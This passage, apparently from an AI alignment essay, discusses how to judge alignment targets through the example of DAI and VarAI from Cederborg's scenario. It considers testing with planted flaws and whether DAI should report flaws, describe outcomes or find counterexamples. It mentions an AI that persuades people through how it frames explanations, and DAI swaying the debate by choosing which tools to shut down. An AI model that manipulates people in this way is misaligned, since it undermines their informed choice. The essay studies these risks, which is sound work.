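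Researchers could test whether AI systems can judge alignment targets by writing new targets, hiding a flaw in each and counting how many flaws an AI finds. The parliament wouldn't be a good test, because Cederborg's explanation of its flaw has been online since 2023 and a model may have learned it in training. Even with new targets, the test would cover only the kinds of flaws that people already know how to plant.

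Until someone runs a test like this, the 2026 results support Chi and Cederborg's main worry more than they ease it. If AI makes it easy to hit an alignment target but not to judge one, people will be ready to launch sooner without knowing any more about what they are launching.

### Between silence and advice

Dave could let DAI report flaws in targets without recommending a target. In Cederborg's scenario this would probably be enough to save humanity, since everyone would drop VarAI once they understood the problem. But if DAI examined ten targets and reported flaws in nine, people would take its report as a recommendation of the tenth. DAI would also need a definition of a flaw. A voter who cares only about suffering might see nothing wrong with humanity's painless disappearance, and by the end of the scenario nobody sees anything wrong with it.

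To avoid judging, DAI could describe what would happen under each target and leave the judgment to people. For VarAI, it might report that average suffering will fall sharply, that people will live for centuries and that the population will reach zero within a few dozen generations. All three statements are true, but a report that begins with the third will leave a different impression from one that mentions it near the end. An AI that explains a future to people can also persuade them to accept it, as in Cederborg's story about the corrigible AI. Armstrong (2018) remarks in *The limits of corrigibility* that nobody has solved even the problem of ensuring that an AI's answers are informative or accurate.

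A narrower kind of help seems safer. People could write down a target's rules, specify a result they would never accept, and ask DAI for a case that produces it. For the parliament, they might ask whether any set of delegates would unanimously agree to a deal that most of them consider worse than an empty future. The answer would be a small table like the one with delegates A, B and C, which anyone could check by hand. DAI would have little room to persuade anyone, especially if it had to return the simplest case.

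It would still have some influence, because people might worry more about a flaw that DAI had demonstrated than about a worse one nobody had thought to ask about. This approach also suits bargaining or voting rules better than VarAI, if VarAI's flaws appear only in what its successor does over many generations.

Someone other than DAI could run this tool, which would let Dave keep his rule of silence. But DAI would then have to decide whether the tool counted as a competing AI project. If DAI allowed some analysis tools and shut down others, it would influence the debate even without discussing targets.

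Dave could also keep DAI silent and try to reduce the hurry. Suppose DAI's rules let the electorate choose a target by a binding vote but forbid any launch for ten years. A shrinking majority could secure its choice now, and analysts would have ten years to look for flaws. But somebody must be able to cancel the launch if the analysts find one. If a simple majority can cancel it, the minority could grow into a majority and stop a target it merely dislikes, so the present majority will again want to launch at once. If cancelling requires nearly everyone's agreement, a target with a flaw that hurts only some people could go ahead even after everyone understands the flaw.

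Cederborg proposes doing as much ATA as possible before anyone launches a limited AI. People can then debate targets without a uniquely powerful AI present, and they can use whatever assistants they like, though those assistants may have opinions of their own. Even identifying one feature that every acceptable target must have would help, because voters in a hurry could then reject any target that clearly lacked it without waiting for input from DAI.
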